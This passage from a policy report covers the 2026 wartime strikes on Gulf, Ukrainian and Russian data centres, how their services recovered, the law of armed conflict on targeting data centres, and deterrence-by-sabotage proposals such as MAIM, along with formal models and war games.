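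The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security division, said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under one name had created a harmful perception of bias. Ding's judge also suspected bias. In April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still upheld the theft convictions.

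Federal law also generally forbids employers from rejecting applicants because of their national origin, with an exception for jobs that require a security clearance. Export rules can require a licence before a foreign citizen sees controlled technology, even inside the United States, but they don't justify treating all non-citizens as suspects. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that the company's export checks had placed unlawful burdens on non-citizen workers.

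The greatest harm from a ban on Chinese citizens would probably be the loss of talent. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, estimated that 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Some of them have since become American citizens, so a ban would affect fewer people than the 38% suggests. But it could drive away others who expected suspicion to spread. Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61% had thought about leaving the country. Far fewer leave, but those who return to China take skills that export controls cannot recover.

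A narrower policy would apply the same checks to everyone with access to weights or critical plant, and would offer help to employees who come under pressure. The SL5 draft already requires staff at SenL-3 and above to report foreign contacts. An employee whose parents are threatened is more likely to report it if the company has promised not to dismiss them for it.

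## What the strikes of 2026 show

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine struck data centres during wars, which produced the first good evidence of what happens when a data centre's equipment is destroyed. Most of these sites mainly provided cloud services (storage and computing rented over the internet), so the strikes are better evidence about ordinary data centres than about AI data centres.

### The Gulf

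On 1 March, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from fire suppression (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Gulf banks lost services. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed a regional IT disruption for its app's failure, without naming Amazon, according to The Stack.

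Like Google in London, Amazon divides each cloud region into zones so that services can survive the loss of one. But in April another attack disrupted a second zone in Bahrain and took the whole region offline. An Oracle data centre in Dubai was also damaged around then. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon suspended some billing, urged customers to move and warned that repairs would take months.

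On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Work on the other two UAE zones continued, and Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Amazon has three sites in Bahrain alone, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), although news reports often described the loss as two sites.

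Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. The Dubai-based company Careem moved its operations overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*.

In March the analyst Sam Winter-Levy predicted that such attacks would become more common and spread beyond the Middle East (Kahn, 2026), and both predictions came true within seven months.

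### Ukraine and Russia

In late September Russia struck several data centres in Kyiv. About 100,000 households had internet problems after an attack on 23 September, according to Ukrainian government figures (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*). One provider, Utels, reconnected most of its customers in about two hours. Another, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half its network.

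On 25 September a strike damaged a data centre belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup, which kept all its services running from backup sites. The next day a Cosmonova data centre had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Stas Yurasov, who runs the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, judged that such strikes could cause local outages but not cut Kyiv off completely, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Could data center strikes cause a total blackout* (2026).

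A strike on 19 October destroyed the equipment and infrastructure at a Datagroup site, and the company said it could not restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

Ukraine had begun to retaliate by then. Its drones hit three of the six data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, on 8, 9 and 11 October. They hit a site belonging to Russia's biggest bank, Sberbank, on 14 October and one serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October. People across Russia could not order taxis, make payments or check their email, and some courts postponed hearings. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes all three companies as reluctant to discuss the damage.

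On 10 November, Yandex reported that it had restored access to 97.16% of customer data in its cloud and could not recover the other 2.84%, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at about 100,000 terabytes, apparently treating the 2.84% as a share of everything in Yandex's cloud. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) describes it as a share of the data the strikes affected, which would make the loss smaller.

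The Russian business daily Vedomosti reported that Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the files on Disk, its file storage service, by 2 December. The same day Russia's defence ministry said its forces had hit another Ukrainian data centre, according to Lenta.ru's *Удары России по Украине 2 декабря* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Site | Services lost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and April | Amazon, UAE and Bahrain | Cloud services, including banking apps | Unfinished after six and a half months; some data lost for good |
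| 23 September | Several sites in Kyiv | Internet problems for about 100,000 households | About two hours for most customers of one provider |
| 26 September | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Several television channels | No time reported |
| 8 to 11 October | Yandex, three sites | Taxis, payments, email and many other companies' services | Most services within about a month; up to six months to replace equipment; some data lost for good |
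| 14 October | Sberbank | Little detail from the company | No time reported |
| 18 October | VKontakte | Little detail from the company | No time reported |
| 19 October | Datagroup | Everything hosted at the site | None possible at the site |

### How long recovery took

A service can be restored long before the building that ran it is repaired. Careem restored its service in one night because it could rent computers elsewhere, while Amazon's damaged sites needed many months of repairs. Data can be restored at once if a copy survives, but is permanently lost if the only copy is destroyed.

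The security lead whom the Harrises interviewed expected the loss of a key component to cause an outage of at least six months. By September, the Gulf repairs had already taken more than six months. The figure of up to six months for Yandex is also a forecast, which industry sources gave the newspaper Kommersant in the first days after the strikes.

These cases make a six-month outage more believable, but they do not confirm the Harrises' claim. The Harrises described a cheap attack on one component of one site in peacetime. Amazon and Yandex suffered open attacks on several sites, and repair crews in a war may have to wait until it is safe to work. Sanctions also make it harder for Yandex to buy new equipment. The public accounts do not show how long the loss of one component would have shut down an otherwise intact site.

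The strikes also showed a limit of ordinary redundancy. Yandex regularly practised shutting down one of its six data centres and moving the work to the others. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that the strikes shut two sites completely and damaged a third. If the six sites were equal in size and had just enough spare capacity to cover the loss of one, losing two would leave enough capacity for 80% of the normal load, and losing three would leave enough for 60%. Yandex's cloud went into emergency mode after the third strike, and the company advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors.

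Planning for one failure at a time is reasonable when failures are independent. If each of six sites has a 2% chance of being down in a given week, three or more will be down together about once every 125 years. That calculation doesn't apply when an attacker targets several sites, because the failures are no longer independent. Amazon had this problem in Bahrain, where it said damage across several zones exceeded what its services could withstand.

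### Cloud services and AI capability

Few of the reported losses involved AI. Russians temporarily lost Yandex's voice assistant and some chatbots, but most of the services that failed were for banking, shopping, transport and communications. A country could lose all of these services and still keep most of its ability to train AI models.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin expects the strikes on Russia to have minimal effect on the global AI race. By one Russian estimate, the country was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. The size of Yandex's machines supports Martin's view. The three supercomputers at the affected sites had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips when Yandex introduced them in 2021. An A100 does roughly a third as much AI calculation as an H100, so the three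 machines equal about 1,200 H100s, less than 0.01% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in May 2026.

The loss may matter much more to Russia itself. Martin notes that Russia cannot easily replace the A100s, because they are American designs and the United States restricts their export. The Moscow Times reports that the sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity. Its source dates from 12 October, before the strikes on Sberbank and VKontakte, so the figure probably covers only Yandex. The affected sites could have held a higher share of Russia's AI chips, since all three of Yandex's supercomputers were there.

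The chips may have survived, however. Martin wrote on 16 October, and ten days later Meduza reported that Yandex had moved all three supercomputers to a new location. Yandex is unlikely to have moved them if most of the hardware was beyond repair. If the machines still work, Russia has lost weeks or months of computing time but has kept its scarcest equipment.

The Sberbank strike is harder to assess. The Associated Press calls the site a data centre and AI hub, while Martin says it was still under construction. An unfinished site has few users to disconnect, so the strike would mainly delay Russia's plans. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the October strikes set the country "far behind in the AI race". This is compatible with Martin's judgement, because the strikes could set Russia back seriously and still have a negligible effect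 on the world as a whole.

None of these cases shows what would happen if a leading AI company lost its largest site. The largest site Epoch AI tracks has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, or roughly 4% of the world's capacity if the recent growth rate has continued. At that rate, new deliveries would replace the lost capacity in about two weeks. The owner would be much worse off than the world as a whole, because most of the new chips would go to other companies and it might have nowhere else to continue a large training run.

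After a strike, a cloud customer without backups may lose irreplaceable data, while an AI company would more likely still have its model but too few chips to continue training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, so a company can easily keep a copy abroad if it accepts a higher risk of theft. It would be harder to keep a spare cluster of a million accelerators.

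### Insurance and the choice of country

Ordinary commercial property insurance usually excludes war damage, so owners who want protection have to buy separate war cover. Martin reports that this cover has become more expensive in the Gulf and expects the region to stay risky after the war. On a $10 billion campus, each extra percentage point of premium costs $100 million a year. A payout also cannot recover lost data or move the owner up the queue for transformers.

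Customers may bear part of the loss. On 11 October Yandex changed its user agreement to treat attacks with drones and other weapons as force majeure (events outside its control) and disclaimed liability for the consequences. Russian market participants expected cloud prices to rise because capacity had become scarce and protecting sites costs money, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

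The Gulf strikes have also made investors more cautious. Pure Data Centre Group paused its planned investments in the Middle East. Iran has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus originally meant to cover ten square miles. In September Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the UAE was revising its AI data centre plans after the attacks. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. Even so, Saudi Arabia and Oman are still committing to sites of several gigawatts.

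This is some evidence that threats against data centres give a state leverage over where companies build, but weaker evidence that they give it leverage over governments. The UAE's review may have led to smaller or better-protected sites without changing its policy towards Iran.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that the United States should decide which kinds of computing work may go to which countries, and under what conditions. A finished model answers users faster when it runs on computers near them. Training depends much less on location, so a company gives up less by keeping it at home. The strikes strengthen this case, since work spread over many regional sites is easier to move than a large training run.

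Brookings also considers risks other than physical attack. A host government may legally demand access to data, and once American companies depend on sites in its country, it can use that dependence as leverage in a dispute. A site that runs a model for local users also needs a copy of the model's weights, which someone could steal. Keeping only training at home would therefore leave much of the risk abroad. Brookings has not yet said which work should stay at home, because the paper is the start of a nine-month project. Google, which builds data centres worldwide, helps fund the project through its charitable arm, Google.org.

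### Air defence, hardening and dispersal

Building at home doesn't remove the problem. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argue that campuses of several gigawatts will become strategic assets that armed forces have to defend. They expect domestic sites in large countries such as the United States and China to be safe from all but the most aggressive attacks, but they worry that much of the economy could come to depend on a few dozen sites. AI computing already appears quite concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest of the 99 sites it covers have 28% of the group's total IT power.

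Vogt and Kollars also describe a threat that requires no physical damage. International companies are building many data centres in Johor, Malaysia, next to Singapore. In a regional conflict, China might press Malaysia to deny American firms access to them. This would be much closer to Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect than a strike would be, because a government would be using its legal authority over the sites.

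Air defence is scarce. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia has too little of it for such a large country. Ukraine is short of American interceptors, partly because the war with Iran has used up stocks. Any system used to protect a data centre is unavailable to protect a power station or a city. Even a good defence doesn't stop everything, because a small chance of success adds up over many attacks.

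Reinforced or underground buildings would limit the damage, but Brookings considers them costly and doubts that they can reliably withstand a long series of cheap attacks or protect the power supply outside the site. Brian Levine, a former US prosecutor, said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) that a data centre can do very little to protect itself from bombing. Owners in peaceful countries would also be paying heavily for protection they will probably never need. Some of the spending may still be worthwhile, because better fire protection and separation between halls also limit damage from accidents.

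Dispersal is meant to keep the remaining sites working when some fail. In the simplified example of Yandex's six equal sites, the normal load needs five, so surviving the loss of any three would take eight sites, or a third more equipment. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $38 million per megawatt, two spare AI sites of 100 megawatts each would cost about $7.6 billion. The spare sites could run work that the owner is prepared to drop in an emergency.

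Dispersing data centres works better for serving users than for training models. Copies of a finished model can run independently in many places, but a training run is hard to spread across distant sites. If a company splits its capacity, each site may therefore support only a smaller run.

Ukraine had some protection because it had stored critical data in allied European countries, according to the Associated Press, while Russian rules require companies to keep data in Russia. The comparison is imperfect because so many Russian businesses depended on Yandex that three strikes had unusually wide effects. Russian companies have since looked for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

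Where laws require data to stay inside a country, customers can either risk losing everything in a strike or copy it abroad and risk a fine. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* suggests that governments may have to change these laws to allow foreign backups. This would cost much less than air defence, but it would give foreign governments more opportunities to seize or inspect the data.

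Backups help only if customers make them and know how to use them. Yandex has responded by applying backup rules by default and opening new zones at undisclosed locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The defaults will probably help more than the secrecy, since large buildings are hard to conceal. Bloomberg Government reports that companies rarely get the chance to practise switching to another site. A drill that takes only one site offline would not have prepared them for what happened in October.

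### When a data centre is a lawful target

The main rules on targets are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Russia, Ukraine, Bahrain and the UAE have joined it. Iran and the United States signed but never ratified it, though many of its basic targeting rules bind them as customary law.

An attacker may strike an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A commercial data centre is normally civilian, so whether it may be attacked usually depends on its current use or its purpose, meaning its intended future use. When it is unclear whether a normally civilian object serves the military, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it does not.

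Even when a site passes both tests, the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. It must also call off the strike if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.

Several justifications offered in 2026 are incomplete by these standards. Iranian state media said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because the site supported US military and intelligence operations. Russia's defence ministry said that the infrastructure it struck on 2 December served Ukraine's armed forces. Military use is a relevant reason, but a lawful strike would also need evidence of that use, a definite advantage and acceptable civilian harm. Iran's declaration that 18 technology companies were legitimate targets is weaker still, because the legal test applies to each site, regardless of who owns it. Retaliation is not a sufficient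 justification either, because the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly to define military action. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual includes industries that sustain a war economically, such as oil exports that pay for it. Most other governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) require a closer connection to the fighting. A data centre that keeps a country's banks and main export businesses running could be a lawful target under the broader definition, but its economic importance alone would not be enough under the narrower one.

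The hardest disagreement concerns sites that serve both civilians and armed forces. The Tallinn Manual on cyber warfare takes the common view that military use can make the whole facility a military objective, even if most of its users are civilians. But lawyers disagree about whether losing the facility's civilian services counts as civilian harm. Some hold that the building's loss does not count because it is now a military objective, so the attacker need only consider harm to people and to other property. The ICRC holds that the loss of its civilian use counts too. If a hospital kept its records there, the two views could lead to opposite conclusions about the same strike.

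The Tallinn Manual reports that most of its experts did not consider data an object in the legal sense, so deleting civilian data would not by itself count as damage to civilian property. The ICRC and some governments reject this view because it would leave essential civilian records with too little protection. Servers hit in a physical strike are objects under either view, but the majority view would still affect how much weight the lost records receive.

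Cloud computing also weakens the case that striking a data centre brings a military advantage. If an army can move its work to another region overnight, as Careem did, destroying one site may gain the attacker very little. The civilians who lose most will be those without backups. The advantage would be greater if the army depended on a cluster it could not replace, which is more likely for a large AI data centre than for ordinary cloud storage.

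An AI site can be especially hard to classify, because the same accelerators may be used to answer questions from the public and analyse intelligence for an army within the same hour. Training runs are also hard to classify, since a general model may have no military use until long after its training ends. An attacker would have to show that military use was the intended purpose, not merely that it was possible.

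The Protocol also requires defenders, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas and to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations. Governments could follow the same principle by running military AI in separate buildings. The civilian sites would then have a stronger claim to protection, but the military ones would be easier to identify, and governments would have to pay for computers they could otherwise have shared.

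## What deterrence theory says about threatened sabotage

The states that struck data centres in 2026 were already at war. Some strategists think the threat of such attacks could help prevent a war by discouraging any state from using AI to dominate the others. They call this deterrence, which means making an action look so dangerous for whoever tries it, or so likely to fail, that nobody attempts it.

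The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect powerful states to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival, because the rival might use it to dominate them or lose control of it. They therefore expect a threatened state to disable the project, starting with covert sabotage and moving up to open cyberattacks and physical strikes if necessary. If every state expects this response, none should try to build superintelligence. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still strike back.

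The argument depends on five premises:

1. Rivals can see a bid for dominance in time.
2. They are able to disrupt it.
3. The disruption sets the project back far enough to matter.
4. The state making the bid believes the threat.
5. The response to sabotage stays limited and does not grow into a larger war.

On this view, the vulnerability of data centres helps keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare it to the exposure that the United States and the Soviet Union preserved in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, when they limited their missile defences so that each could still be hit by the other's weapons. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

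IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also breaks the argument into premises. It gives the first about a 70% probability, which depends largely on China recognising how large an advantage advanced AI could bring. If each of the five premises above independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 17%. The real figure is probably higher because the premises are probably not independent. For example, a state that is good at spying on AI projects is probably also good at sabotaging them. Even so, an argument that needs all five premises to be true could easily fail.

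### When the threat is strong enough

Suppose a state gains *G* if its bid succeeds and loses *L* if a rival sabotages it, both compared with not trying. If the chance of successful sabotage is *p*, the average value of trying is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

The threat deters the state when this value is negative, which happens when:

p > G ÷ (G + L)

With *G* = 100 and *L* = 50, the chance of sabotage has to exceed two thirds. For sabotage to succeed, the rival must notice the bid, decide to act and then disable the project, so *p* is the product of three probabilities. Modest protection can push it below the threshold:

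| Data centres | Rival notices | Rival acts | Sabotage works | Chance of sabotage | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One visible, ordinary site | 90% | 95% | 90% | 77% | Yes |
| One hidden site | 70% | 95% | 90% | 60% | No |
| One hardened site | 90% | 95% | 70% | 60% | No |
| Three separate sites | 90% | 95% | 73% | 62% | No |

The last row assumes that any one of the three sites could finish the project, so the rival has to disable all three (0.9³ = 73%). This assumption overstates the benefit of dispersal, because a large training run is hard to continue on a third of the chips.

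The result depends at least as much on *L*. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that a state that halts its programme loses much the same as one whose programme is sabotaged. If so, *L* is close to zero, and only near-certain sabotage would deter. With *L* = 10, for example, the threshold rises to 91%.

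A rival could raise *L* by threatening something besides the AI project. If *L* were 200, a one-in-three chance would be enough to deter. Deterrence theorists call such a threat punishment, as opposed to denial, which only makes the attempt likely to fail. *Refining MAIM*, a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that punishment carries much higher risks of escalation.

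Fear of the rival also raises *G*. If a state expects to lose the race by holding back, its gain from trying includes avoiding that defeat. Raising *G* from 100 to 300 raises the threshold from 67% to 86%. Evidence that the rival is also holding back would lower the threshold, so MAIM should work better when each side can verify the other's restraint.

These numbers are invented, and the model is highly simplified. It assumes that leaders know the odds and care only about the average result, but a cautious leader might give up at a much lower risk. It treats sabotage as all or nothing, although most sabotage would cause a delay. It also omits what the rival would lose by carrying out the threat.

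### Seeing a bid in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, describes four difficulties in monitoring AI projects. First, spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with a strong model that had needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Second, progress may come faster than intelligence agencies can follow. Third, there are many projects to watch, with at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models. Fourth, spying to monitor a project looks just like spying to steal from it, and could provoke a crisis.

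Because of these difficulties, a state might miss a real breakthrough, or it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. False alarms could easily outnumber real cases, as in staff screening. If 5 of 100 large AI projects were real bids, and an intelligence agency flagged 90% of the real bids and 10% of the other projects, a government that attacked every flagged project would hit about two ordinary projects for every real bid. Arnold adds that each side would know the other might make this mistake, which gives both a reason to strike first.

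Rivals also need to agree on what counts as a bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a very large number of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human help. The MIRI essay objects that this leaves very little margin for error, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A model built to write better software will usually also be better at AI research, so a rule that allows one and forbids the other would be hard to apply. Developers also cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

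The essay therefore proposes drawing red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor and interrupt, and chip production has fewer substitutes than anything else an AI data centre needs. Such early red lines would delay the benefits of advanced AI as well as its dangers.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. The comparison only partly works, because everyone can see a blackout, while a data centre running a recursion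 might look from outside like any other busy data centre.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr predicts that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others, so he doubts that there will be a single moment to watch for. If he is right, rivals will have plenty of time to act but no obvious point at which to do so. Very sudden progress would be easy to recognise, but rivals would have no time to respond. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works best between these extremes, if AI recursively improves itself in a recognisable way over several months, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

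Proponents of deterrence by sabotage think the threat would push states to accept inspections, and that inspections would make bids for AI dominance easier to detect. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies, and needs the threat to obtain inspections. States could break the circle with ordinary spying, but they would then make their first threats when their information was worst.

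### Setting a project back

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that sabotage would work well enough, because a state could rebuild a damaged data centre, move the training elsewhere or put its most important sites underground. The MIRI essay adds that developers watch training runs closely and can return to an earlier checkpoint if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware is spread across many sites and operators, so an owner might notice an attack and switch off the remaining machines before it reached them.

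Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and produce too much heat to be put underground easily, that security at most labs is poor, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The Harrises' visit gives some support to the security claim, at least for one site. But blocking the chip supply would work slowly and would do little against a recursion that had already begun.

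Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection if the aim is to stop a whole country's AI development, but stopping one project could take far fewer strikes because its training may depend on a handful of very large sites. For example, destroying the five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks could cripple several leading projects, but would leave 72% of the tracked IT power available to restart those projects.

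Delay may be enough in some cases. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. Sabotage that stopped the leader for six months would erase that lead. The former leader would then have a reason to sabotage its rival, and both might continue at a slower pace. Wildeford and Delaney also note that China could stay close by stealing a model's weights. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments below their article that such theft is arguably a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap.

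### Making the threat believable without starting a war

Sabotage has to frighten the other side without provoking it too much. Wildeford and Delaney's main objection is that the targeted state could deter the sabotage. In 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would have to weigh that risk before attacking an American AI project. A missile strike would be even riskier. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

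Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same nuclear threat as evidence that vague red lines work. But if that threat deters rivals from attacking the American power grid, it might also deter them from attacking American data centres, which would make Hendrycks and Khoja's own proposal less credible.

Critics also dispute the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time to respond and usually easy to trace, and the victim can retaliate with its surviving weapons. Wildeford and Delaney find that AI development lacks most of these features. According to Mazarr, peace lasted during the Cold War because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on each side being ready to strike first. He, Rehman and Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

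Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption, meaning an attack before the danger arrives, rather than retaliation. A state therefore doesn't need to be able to strike back after an attack, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. This is a good answer to the claim that MAIM fails because it differs from nuclear deterrence, but it doesn't remove the danger of a mistaken attack, which is greater when a state has to act before anything has happened to it.

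They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. States would be tempted to attack each other's AI projects with or without a doctrine, and clear steps of escalation would at least let a rival back down early. Even if MAIM failed to stop a determined state, it could still be useful, because that state would have to spend resources on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. This is a considerably weaker claim, since MAIM would then only slow a bid for superintelligence and make it more obvious, rather than prevent it.

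The most credible threats are also the least effective. Few people would doubt that states will spy on each other's labs and try to corrupt their training runs, but developers can usually recover from that. Missile strikes would do more damage, so fewer people expect them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

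In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing worries that governments could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a coordinated attack, especially if they already distrust each other. Xiao does not discuss MAIM, but the concern applies to it. A government that expected covert sabotage might suspect foreign interference when a chiller failed or a bolt on a power line was badly tightened. Xiao rejects the idea that the relationship between China and the United States is mainly a race, and wants the two countries to set up ways to communicate about AI incidents and practise handling such misunderstandings together.

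Whether Beijing would carry out a threat also depends on how it expects AI competition to unfold. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which the use of AI matters as much as the most powerful model, and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. If Beijing shares this view, it has little reason to risk war to prevent such a moment.

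### What formal models add

RAND's Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a normal and a faster, riskier pace. They are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The winner receives *A* and the other country receives *B*. If only one country speeds up, the slower one's chance of winning falls from 50% to *x*. If either speeds up, both bear a cost *c* from the added danger. When the other country keeps to the normal pace, speeding up pays if:

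(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the left side is 16. If *c* is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by speeding up whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at the normal pace. If *c* is 25, neither gains by speeding up alone, so restraint can last if each trusts the other to keep to it. The three researchers conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's commitments.

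Their model doesn't include sabotage, but adding it suggests that delay alone could help sustain restraint. If sabotage slowed a country that sped up, so that its careful rival's chance of winning rose from 30% to 45%, the left side would fall from 16 to 4. Restraint could then last even with *c* at 10. This requires each side to sabotage the other only if it speeds up, because if both sabotage each other regardless, neither gains anything by holding back.

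*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry as a game. In the basic version, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding new superweapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Growing shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage under MAIM will make sabotage unnecessary, whereas Root's players carry it out.

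Shared danger may not be enough to slow an AI race. David Tan models a race in which faster development raises the risk of a catastrophe that would harm both countries. Caution protects a country only if its rival is cautious too, because either one could cause the catastrophe. Tan uses the model to explain why the United States and China are speeding up although both acknowledge the danger.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, come closest to addressing the physical dependencies of data centres. They map how accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled workers contribute to a country's AI power. Each country can increase its own supply of these inputs or try to reduce its rival's. Time lags matter in their model because a country with plenty of chips may still have to wait for the electricity and water to run them. A rival could also delay a site without attacking it, for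 example by using propaganda to stir up local opposition to its power or water projects.

Their model is a diagram of causes and effects without numerical results, so it cannot show which input is the best target or whether a threat would deter anyone. They plan to turn it into a simulation, but its results would still depend on assumptions about the value of winning and the losses from war, as those of the other models do. Such models can show which assumptions lead to conflict, but they can't establish that those assumptions are true.

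### What players did in war games

War games study sabotage with human players instead of equations. The MIRI essay draws on its author's observations of two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but even unrestricted cyberattacks and physical strikes never halted AI development. These results, which the essay calls a limited sample, support the view that sabotage delays AI without stopping it, though a game's designers decide how much damage an attack does.

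In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on an exercise they ran six times, in which participants advised the US president. The participants first learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government support. They had intelligence reports but still had to judge whether the technical claims were true. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, while those more worried about safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China. Whether a country would carry out a threat may therefore depend on which advisers its leader consults.

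In a strategy game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of the game Intelligence Rising in Paris, in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. In both cases, pressure on a rival's AI led towards a wider conflict, as MAIM's critics fear, although players in a game do not face the real consequences of war.

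### Whether the 2026 strikes test the theory

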